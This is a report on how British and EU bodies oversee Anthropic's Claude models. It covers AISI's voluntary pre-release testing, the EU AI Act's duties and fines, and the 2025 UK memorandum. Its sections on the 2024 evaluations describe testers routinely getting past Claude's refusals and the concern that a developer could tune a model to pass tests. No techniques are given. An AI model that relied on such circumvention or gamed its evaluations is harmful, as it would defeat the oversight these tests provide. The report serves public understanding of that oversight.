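# Anthropic's relations with UK and EU authorities, 2023 to 2026

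## The British and European bodies and what each can require

Anthropic, founded in San Francisco in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, develops the Claude family of AI models. A model that can find software flaws or guide laboratory work can help attackers as well as defenders, so governments want to see such models before release rather than only react afterward.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside government, has no legal powers and tests Claude models with Anthropic's permission. It was already doing so in 2024. In the European Union, the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places binding duties on Anthropic. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance but had no enforcement powers until August 2026.

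### AISI, a tester without a right of entry

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Ministers made the taskforce permanent that November, when they hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. They called it the AI Safety Institute, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

AISI began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which a new prime minister broke up in July 2026. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI and responsibility for AI strategy move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Many accounts still place AISI in DSIT. Science and innovation went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, works across both departments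 and attends cabinet, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, written for BCS, the professional body for computing. The move brings AISI closer to the prime minister but gives it no new power over developers.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* lists AISI's share of the research settlement as £240 million. Spread over the four years from 2026–27, that is £60 million a year, which looks like flat funding at best. DSIT (2026), in an annual report published a week before the department was abolished, credited AISI with tests of more than 30 advanced models and with access agreements covering the major frontier developers.

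How much the AI Security Institute (AISI) learns about a model depends heavily on how long it has access. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published after about a year of testing, describes three levels of effort. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The standard level adds manual work, such as finding new ways to attack the model's safeguards, and takes one to two weeks. The deepest level can need several weeks, because specialists probe the model at length and researchers may test whether people do a task better with the model than with an internet search. A developer that hands over a model ten days before launch therefore in effect decides how closely AISI can test it before release. AISI also warned that the science was too young for its tests to certify a model as safe. It instead offered an independent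 check on a company's claims, feedback on weak safeguards and, as part of the state, knowledge of national security threats that a company may lack.

AISI has no legal right to examine models and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) and set out what voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. A month earlier, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) compared the present moment to 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The 1833 Act gave those inspectors the right to enter mills, a kind of legal power that AISI lacks.

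### Whether a British law has changed this

This had not happened by the time the committee reported on 18 November 2026, though the government had taken first steps. Its earlier promise to a previous committee of MPs was broader. *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from the lawyers' society SCL, reports that ministers agreed AI needed its own legislation, planned a consultation on binding rules for the most powerful models and undertook to put AISI on a statutory footing. Even then, the stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, which falls short of a right to demand a model. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain had still not announced mandatory testing before release by August 2026. Narayan had told Parliament in July that legislation might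 eventually play a part, but pointed out that AISI already received recent models early.

Ministers then turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which they had introduced in November 2025 to raise security standards for essential services and their key suppliers. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would look at using the bill's regime to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It urged developers who could not control a system's risks to "not release the system", but ministers had no power to stop a release.

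A week later the government tabled an amendment, and accounts of it differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for government to learn how AI security incidents happen and to prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow. Writing for the opinion site UnHerd, Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them run tests and sanction those that refuse. Both accounts may be right, because a clause with a modest stated purpose can be worded broadly. On Smith's account, a developer such as Anthropic would come into scope as a critical supplier, for instance because an energy company or a data centre uses its model. This route fits a model already used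 in essential services better than one not yet released.

Smith also objected that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that regulation delays them. The evidence was research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The higher EU figure fits the argument, but Britain has no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%.

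The committee published its report a month after the amendment appeared and listed ten gaps in British law. These still included the lack of statutory powers for model access, along with the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to halt deployment.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU, by contrast, started with a law, the AI Act. It applies to Anthropic because the company offers Claude in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The Act calls a model like Claude a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and sorts such models into two tiers.

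Article 53 covers every provider of a GPAI model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must tell businesses that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements, but the exemption does not apply to Anthropic because its Claude models are closed.

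Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that could spread from the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, which means trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models and their hardware against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

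A model falls into this upper tier by presumption if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb shows the scale: training takes roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore needs

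6 × 10^11 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations,

which puts it just over the line. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may also designate a smaller model that it considers as capable as the large ones.

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the Code of Practice of July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as voluntary and lists Anthropic among the signatories. The duties are mandatory, so a company that declines to sign must show compliance another way.

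### What the AI Office can do, and from when

Under the Act, the Commission alone supervises GPAI models, through the AI Office. The office can ask a provider for its documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

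The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's turnover is far above €500 million, the level at which 3% equals €15 million, so its maximum fine is 3% of turnover.

According to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them one year later for new models, and has to wait two years for models that were already on the market. Between August 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic therefore had legal duties for any new Claude model, but the Commission could not yet fine it for neglecting them. Claude models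 that were on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify its digital laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main change to the AI Act was a delay to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as hiring and credit. The draft did not change the dates, duties or maximum fine for GPAI models. It would also have expanded the AI Office's role by putting it in charge of applications that a company builds on its own model, such as Anthropic's Claude app.

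The AI Office does not, however, license models. A provider must do its own testing and paperwork, but the Act does not require it to submit each new model and wait for approval. The Act also applies to models placed on the EU market, so a company that keeps a model out of the EU largely keeps it out of the AI Office's reach, which considerably weakens the threat of a recall.

### Two bodies at the edge

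ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises EU institutions and member states on digital security and helps them prepare for attacks. It has no role in supervising GPAI models. It has good reason to want access to a model that finds software flaws, but the AI Act gives it no right to that access.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, is AISI's American counterpart. Its tests are also voluntary. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, by the solicitor Tom Whittaker, describes the work that Anthropic and OpenAI reported with both institutes in October 2025 as voluntary. Other parts of the US government can compel Anthropic, however. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in 2026, a US directive on foreign nationals'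 access led the company to suspend access for all customers. An order from Washington can therefore cut off European testers and users, whatever Anthropic has agreed with them.

### Four kinds of tie

News reports often run together four different relationships under words like "access" and "partnership".

Access for testing lets an outside body examine a model to learn what it can do and how well its safeguards work. This is AISI's role, and access is most valuable before deployment, while the developer can still change the model or delay its release.

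With access for cyber defence, officials use a model on their own systems to find weaknesses before attackers do. The Cabinet Office reported that two pilots of frontier AI had helped identify and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. This access is separate from access for safety testing, and a body can have either without the other.

Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with DSIT in February 2025. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do together and normally has no legal force, so either side can let it lapse without breaking the law.

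Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires Anthropic to report serious incidents. The Act defines these by their results, such as a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so it is not clear that a near miss counts. British ministers have been considering near misses, but Britain had no general duty to report AI incidents in force when the committee wrote.

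| Body | What it can seek from Anthropic | What stands behind the request |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | A model to test, before or after release | Anthropic's consent |
| UK ministers | Incident information, and possibly inspections and tests, under the October 2026 amendment | No power in force as of the committee's November 2026 report |
| AI Office (EU) | Documents, incident reports, access to evaluate a model, restriction or withdrawal from the EU market | The AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
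| ENISA (EU) | A model or information for cyber defence | Anthropic's consent |
| CAISI (US) | A model to test | Anthropic's consent, though other US bodies can issue binding orders |

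## 2023 to 2024: the UK institute's first access to Claude models

Britain's access to Claude models goes back to a May 2023 meeting in Downing Street, to which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had invited the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), all three agreed to let a new government taskforce, AISI's forerunner, test their latest models before release. Sunak announced the deal in weaker terms on 12 June, telling a London technology conference that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (UK government, 2023).

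That phrase is vague enough to cover a month with an unreleased model and, arguably, a research account for a model already on sale. TIME reported that officials and companies had negotiated the wording but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street then had to work out what the government had obtained.

Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Whoever holds the weights can run, alter and study a model without its developer's help. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions on protecting them from theft, and giving them to one government would invite requests from other governments. Officials dropped the request once they saw they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

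Testing on a company's own computers raised another problem, because its staff could watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log AISI's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves. AISI's testers agreed not to type classified information into the models and to ask about stand-ins, such as a harmless virus. A model that can plan a difficult experiment with a harmless virus can probably do so with a dangerous one. According to TIME, AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this way. The compromise depended on trust, since an outside tester can hardly check what a company records on its own servers.

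### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 produced a joint text on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Anthropic took part in the session, along with OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. The participants recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and agreed that these tests should take place before and after deployment.

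In the text, no company promises to hand over a particular model. The text sets no minimum testing period and does not oblige anyone to act on the results. It gives governments a role in testing models "developed within their countries". Read literally, that makes testing Claude mainly a matter for the US government, although the text also preserves other governments' right to protect their citizens from models used on their territory.

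In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the outcome a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release, and welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen Britain's "privileged access". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more careful in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). He welcomed AISI and looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but did not mention access to any model.

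By February 2024 the official account had become more definite. Hogarth (2024), AISI's chair, wrote in the *third progress report* that nine leading companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and that AISI had already begun pre-deployment tests on models from leading companies. Readers could reasonably have expected AISI to get access to the next Claude model before its public release.

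### Claude 3 and the dispute of spring 2024

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 without giving AISI a chance to test it first. Politico reported this in an April article, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #34* summarised. According to the article, OpenAI and Meta had not shared models before release either, and only Google DeepMind had. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement," though he also said that Anthropic was working with AISI on how such testing might work.

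Other companies were blunter, with Meta's spokesperson arguing that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. Unnamed people at the developers worried that testing could leak trade secrets or delay releases.

As Clark said, testing a model before launch is difficult. A developer may keep changing the model until shortly before launch, while a careful evaluation takes weeks. The AI Security Institute later said that, to save time, it designed its tests and drafted the format of its reports before it received a model. It was also considering whether to do most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier version close enough to the final model. It was not settled how close the proxy had to be, and a developer could still make important changes to the model after the tests.

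The Center for AI Safety concluded that the companies had failed to uphold their commitments. The Bletchley text alone does not support so strong a conclusion, since Anthropic had not promised access to any specific model. The June 2023 announcement supports it more, though "early or priority" is open to interpretation. The strongest support is TIME's later account of the Downing Street meeting, according to which the companies agreed to give access before release. Anthropic therefore probably fell short of what it had told Sunak in private, but it did not clearly break any published commitment, and ministers had little they could enforce in either case.

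AISI's own statements added to the confusion. In February, Hogarth had written about tests on "models" from several "companies". In May, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) mentioned "real engagement" from the leading companies and one frontier model that AISI had tested before deployment. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later listed among the models AISI had tested before launch.

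### Testing without permission: the May 2024 results

UK AISI could test publicly available models without their developers' help. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published in May 2024, covers five such models from major developers and identifies them only by colour. Most answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several solved simple hacking exercises for high-school students but struggled with exercises for university students. The two best completed 20–40% of software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and no model completed a longer one. Simple methods got past the safeguards of every model that AISI attacked.

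AISI identified the five models only by colour, so readers cannot tell whether Claude was one of them. AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model, which the public did not receive.

### June 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, three months after Claude 3, and announced that it had recently given AISI the model for a safety evaluation before release. AISI completed its tests and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) under a memorandum that British and American ministers had signed in April. The US institute reached its own agreement with Anthropic two months after receiving the results.

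In *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, Hersey (2024) called the disclosure a "rare move". By then, AISI had reportedly received unreleased models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It planned to publish some of its results later.

In its announcement, Anthropic did not say what AISI found, how long it had access, what it tested or whether Anthropic had changed anything as a result. Anthropic did say it had concluded from its own adversarial testing that the model remained at "ASL-2", a level on the company's scale of how dangerous a model is. A quick reader could easily mistake this for AISI's verdict, because it appears next to the statement about AISI's testing, under a heading about safety.

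The closest thing to published results came five months later, when AISI reported scores for the June model to compare it with its successor. Those scores come from the later exercise, so they don't show what AISI told Anthropic in June.

The June test still benefited both sides. After a spring of bad press, Anthropic could say that a government body had tested its model, without having to publish the results. AISI got access to a leading model before launch, and could show ministers and other developers that Clark's difficulties were solvable.

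### November 2024: the joint test

The next test is much better documented. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under the same name, on 22 October 2024. AISI and the US institute had both tested it and shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the launch. On 19 November, four weeks after the release, they published a summary, US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a long technical report. This was the first time the two institutes had released results from parallel tests of a model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

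For the joint testing, US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests but worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. The tests covered four domains: biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguards. In their technical report, the institutes described the access only as "a limited period" before release, without giving dates or a number of days. They compared the model with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three.

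In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers gave it a goal and software tools, such as a command line. The model proposed an action, the testers' system carried it out in an isolated environment and returned the result, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Staff first tried the tests on practice tasks, fixed problems that might hold the model back, and then ran the full set.

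All the scores that follow are for models from 2024, which later Claude models have far surpassed. This report includes the scores for what they show about the testing.

| Domain and tester | Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, UK | 29 tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% |
| Cyber, UK | 14 tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| Cyber, US | 40 public competition challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
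| AI development, US | 9 machine-learning tasks, average score | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering, UK | Tasks such as fixing faulty servers | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning, UK | Tasks such as research and interpreting data | 47% | 35% |

The cyber scores count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This measure suits hacking, where an attacker can often try again, but it makes an unreliable model look better than it is. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. On the American challenges, the upgraded Claude solved 32.5% of tasks within ten attempts but succeeded in only 26.5% of individual attempts.

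The samples were also small. At apprentice level, which AISI defined as one to three years of professional experience, the new model and the old one differed by a single task, five of 14 (36%) against four (29%). The institutes estimated their error by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. For five successes out of 14, that gives about 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the models. On the American challenges, the new model also trailed by one task, 13 against 14.

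The manual tests showed more clearly what the model could not do. AISI's experts gave it hints on tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. In one hard exercise, it consistently found two of three weaknesses but could not complete the central step, even with extra hints. In another, it failed to produce a working attack even after testers supplied the right approach and some of the code. In the American tests, no model solved any challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. An official who read these results in late 2024 could reasonably have concluded that the model was useful to a beginner but posed little threat on its own.

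TIME reported that the institutes had found Claude better than any other model they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research. The average scores support this only weakly. The American test asked a model to improve machine-learning programs, on a scale from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best human result. The upgraded Claude scored 57%, with no statistically significant improvement over the June version. The runner-up scored 48% according to the published summary, but its task-by-task results average 46%. In AISI's own software tests, Claude led by two points, and AISI disclosed that it had not run some tasks the intended number of times.

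### Biology and safeguards

Only the US institute published biology results. It used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The upgraded Claude did clearly worse than human experts on planning DNA cloning, laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and roughly matched them on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and proteins when it had software for analysing biological sequences.

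*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, presented the biology and safeguard results as alarming and pointed to the model's expert-level performance with tools. The tool result showed that testers can underrate a model if they examine it without the software that real users have. But it was weak evidence of danger, because it concerned one type of multiple-choice question about ordinary research. The US institute had not tested knowledge of biological weapons, and it recommended laboratory studies with human participants to find out whether such a model really helps.

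AISI also tested the model's biological abilities but withheld its findings. That was defensible, because results about dangerous biology can themselves be dangerous to publish, but it means the public has only the less sensitive part of the biology assessment and lacks the results where the stakes may have been highest.

The safeguard findings were the least flattering to Anthropic. Both institutes tried to get the model to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. AISI used public and private sets of requests, including one about criminal activity developed with advice from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. In most cases the institutes got past the built-in safeguards. Some techniques AISI had developed against the June model still worked unchanged. One of them barely affected the model's accuracy on harmless science questions, which suggests that it did not make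 the model less capable.

AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes added that other companies' models had the same weakness, and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, which the institutes had not tested. The finding therefore covers the model's refusals rather than all of Anthropic's protections.

### Was the access too shallow?

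Criticism of AISI's access had begun on the day of the June launch. Stein-Perlman (2024) argued in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on an AI risk forum, that AISI seemed to have received only "maximally shallow access". On this view, AISI had used the model much as a customer would, with its refusals in place. Testers who keep running into refusals may underestimate what a model can do, while users have months to find a way around the refusals.

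The argument rested largely on the assumption that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had given any. Stein-Perlman also noted that Anthropic's report on the model described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Stein-Perlman contrasted Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn down or switch off safety filters.

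The AI Security Institute's own account of what good testing requires supports the principle behind the criticism. It wanted a "helpful-only" version of each model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the release version. It also wanted to be able to switch off other safeguards and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen material. It asked for regular technical discussions with the developer, including the results of the company's own tests. It did not disclose which companies had met these conditions.

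According to the joint report, the US institute used a helpful-only version of the upgraded Claude to score the answers in its safeguard tests, because an ordinary model might refuse to read the harmful material. This is evidence against the strongest version of the criticism, since it means that by autumn 2024 Anthropic had given at least one of the two institutes a model that was not available to the public.

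That is weaker evidence than it first appears, because US AISI and UK AISI described the helpful-only model as a grader and gave no capability scores for it. They said they tested the version that customers could later use. AISI reported no test on a helpful-only Claude, and neither institute reported fine-tuning one. Stein-Perlman's inference about what happened in June remains plausible but unproven.

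It is harder to judge how much the missing access distorted the results. When testers can get past a model's refusals with familiar techniques, a helpful-only version adds less than it would if the safeguards were strong. The multiple-choice biology questions were also harmless enough that refusals were unlikely to matter much. Clever prompts can't substitute for fine-tuning, though, and an attacker who can train a model may bring out abilities that ordinary use does not reveal.

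Lack of time probably weakened the results at least as much. AISI tried only one agent design in its cyber tests and did not adapt it to particular tasks. It had to correct some severe errors in its tools after running the full set of tests, and two of the fixes raised the scores. The institutes expected users to find more ways to improve the model's performance and defeat its safeguards. They also spent much less on running the tests than it would cost to pay a person to do the same work, so a well-funded attacker could have gone further. All of these limits suggest that the tests underestimated what the model could do.

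AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, broadly accepted this. He told TIME that, at the current level of access, some of the experiments needed for more confidence were possible only inside the companies. AISI did not yet have the staff or equipment to examine a model's weights. Irving said it would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if that changed.

### Could a result have delayed a launch?

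The AI Security Institute (AISI) had no legal power to stop a release, so after a bad result it could delay one only by persuading Anthropic. That would have been easier if they had agreed in advance on a threshold, a test result that would be a reason to wait, but AISI had only begun to define such thresholds in 2024. In the joint report, the institutes told readers not to treat their results as indicating whether the model was safe or suitable for release.

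The published findings about the model's capabilities would hardly have justified delaying its release, so the case for waiting rested on the safeguards. Anthropic had seen the institutes' initial findings and released the model on 22 October anyway. That decision can reasonably be defended, because getting past a model's refusals does limited harm if the model has little dangerous help to give. But this defence depends on accurate measurements of what the model could do, and those measurements came from a short test that probably understated its abilities.

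The tests may have led Anthropic to change something before launch, or AISI's unpublished biology findings may have played a part. TIME reported that AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them. That policy made it easier for companies to cooperate, but it also meant that in 2024 AISI could not show the public that its testing had made a Claude model safer.

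Most of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) work did not involve this kind of access. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, and TIME counted at least three frontier models that it had tested before launch. AISI needed the companies' goodwill for those tests, and officials had concluded during the argument over model weights that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

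## February 2025: the memorandum with the UK science department

On 13 February 2025 Dario Amodei and Peter Kyle, the minister in charge of DSIT, signed a memorandum of understanding on "AI opportunities". DSIT, whose institute tested Claude, now also planned to use it in public services and hoped that Anthropic would help the British economy grow.

### The text, clause by clause

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is short. It opens with a general statement that both sides see AI as a "defining opportunity" and want to work together on it.

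In the memorandum's most concrete clause, DSIT and Anthropic were "collaborating to explore" how advanced AI could improve the way people find government information and use services online. The government committed to prioritising public needs, privacy and trust. Anthropic did not commit to supplying a product or staff, or to meeting any deadline.

The two sides merely "intend" to explore four further subjects. One is science, where they would combine Anthropic's technology with British research and data. Another is the supply chain for advanced AI and Britain's future infrastructure, which probably means chips and data centres, though the text mentions neither. A third is the use of Anthropic's tools by startups and universities. The last is the government's use of Anthropic's Economic Index, a measure of how people use AI at work, based on anonymised conversations with Claude. Anthropic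 had launched the index that week, so this was the only item it could deliver immediately.

Some British public bodies were using Claude before the memorandum gave Anthropic a relationship with a national department. In its announcement, Anthropic cited Swindon Borough Council, which used the model to turn complex documents into easier formats for people with learning disabilities.

The closing lines describe the memorandum as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". They add that it "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which is clumsily worded but presumably means that signing should neither help nor harm anyone's chance of a contract. Anthropic's April 2026 memorandum with Australia is clearer, since the Australian Government (2026) expressly ruled out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions.

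The memorandum mentions no money and does not make the relationship exclusive. In a press release the next day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, UK ministers made clear that they wanted more such deals. They credited the Anthropic agreement to DSIT's new Sovereign AI unit, so the agreement did not originate with AISI.

### Whether AISI gained access to Claude

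The memorandum's only clause on AISI commits DSIT and Anthropic to "continue their research collaboration" through the institute, to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose, and to work together on reducing those risks. "Will continue" is firmer than "intend to explore", but the memorandum grants no access to any model. Nor does the clause mention unreleased models, the length of a test or versions of Claude without refusals, which were the points in dispute in 2024. Anthropic could have honoured the clause by helping AISI study a model already on sale.

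The reference to "binding agreements" allows for other contracts, and DSIT later reported that AISI had access agreements covering the major developers. The practical terms of AISI's testing are therefore probably in a separate document, which neither side appears to have published.

The memorandum may still have been somewhat useful to AISI. A cabinet minister and Anthropic's chief executive had publicly endorsed the collaboration, so ending it quietly would have been awkward for the company.

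### From Safety to Security

The government published the memorandum on 14 February, the day Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The British government cited concerns about "global governance" and national security.

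Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but said Britain could not enjoy the benefits of AI without reducing its risks.

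Critics thought the government was giving up part of its work on AI safety. In the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) saw the change as part of a strategy of aligning with the Trump administration. Vice-President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and Meyer thought Kyle's message was very similar. Meyer added that AISI no longer seemed to be studying how people might lose control of an AI system. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune that the government risked neglecting harms, such as discrimination, that it had earlier promised to tackle through AISI.

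The critics had a good case on bias. Kyle insisted that AISI's work "won't change", and Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start. But AISI had earlier invited grant applications on societal harms, including bias in AI systems used for transport and emergency services. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said that other DSIT programmes, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge, were dealing with bias. This suggests that the government had narrowed AISI's remit, though it had not abandoned work on bias.

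The same letter seems to weaken Meyer's point about loss of control. Kyle cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that "we cannot afford to ignore" such risks. AISI also kept some of its research on society. It later featured on its website a study, published in the journal Science, of how chatbots persuade people.

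It is harder to tell how much Washington influenced the change. The timing fits Meyer's reading, but "opportunity" was already the British government's slogan. The government had launched an AI Opportunities Action Plan in January, before the Paris summit.

The renaming made little difference to Anthropic, because AISI still covered every subject on which it had tested Claude in 2024. Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which if anything meant more scrutiny for Anthropic's competitors.

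### How Anthropic won the GOV.UK assistant

The clause on public services led within a year to a project for GOV.UK, the government's main website. DSIT wanted to add an AI agent that could answer questions and carry out tasks such as filling in a form.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (DSIT) set out the plan in its *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the signing. The plan had three phases. In "Scan", DSIT had already worked with AI vendors in "two-way partnerships" to learn what agents could do. In "Pilot", it would test an agent on a few tasks, such as career guidance for young people. In "Scale", it would offer a national service for everyone if the pilot succeeded.

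DSIT wanted companies that were building agents on their own large language models, a description that few companies in the world fit. It told consultancies, and firms that install or license AI, that the first tenders would not suit them unless they joined another bidder.

In August, ministers asked AI labs to lend specialists for six to twelve months to build a prototype with civil servants, according to the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*. The government would keep ownership of the product. The tender opened on 18 August and closed on 12 September. It was an open competition for a contract with an estimated value of £0, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025). The contract would run from October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027.

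An estimate of zero fits a request for borrowed staff, so Anthropic probably expected little or no payment for the pilot. DSIT does not appear to have published an award notice, so it is unclear whether any payment followed, how many companies bid, or why Anthropic won.

DSIT announced its choice on 27 January 2026 in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. The assistant would be optional for the public and would serve jobseekers first. Anthropic said it would give career advice, help people find training and direct them to the right service. It would also keep information from earlier conversations, though users could control what it kept or opt out. Anthropic engineers would work with staff of the Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind GOV.UK, so that the government could eventually maintain the system itself.

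The memorandum may have helped Anthropic win. The company called the assistant "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since the signing, which is hard to reconcile with an open competition in which the memorandum was not supposed to count. Anthropic was the first company to sign such an agreement, and the partnerships of the "Scan" phase probably included its own. If so, it had a good idea of what officials wanted before the tender opened. Suppliers often gain this kind of head start legitimately, and there is no public evidence that DSIT broke its own rules.

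In March 2026, an MP asked about the pilot's effects on user satisfaction, call-centre volumes and the accuracy of information. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, replied for DSIT on 16 March that the pilot would be "concluding soon" and that an evaluation would follow, but gave no figures. The government does not appear to have published that evaluation by late 2026.

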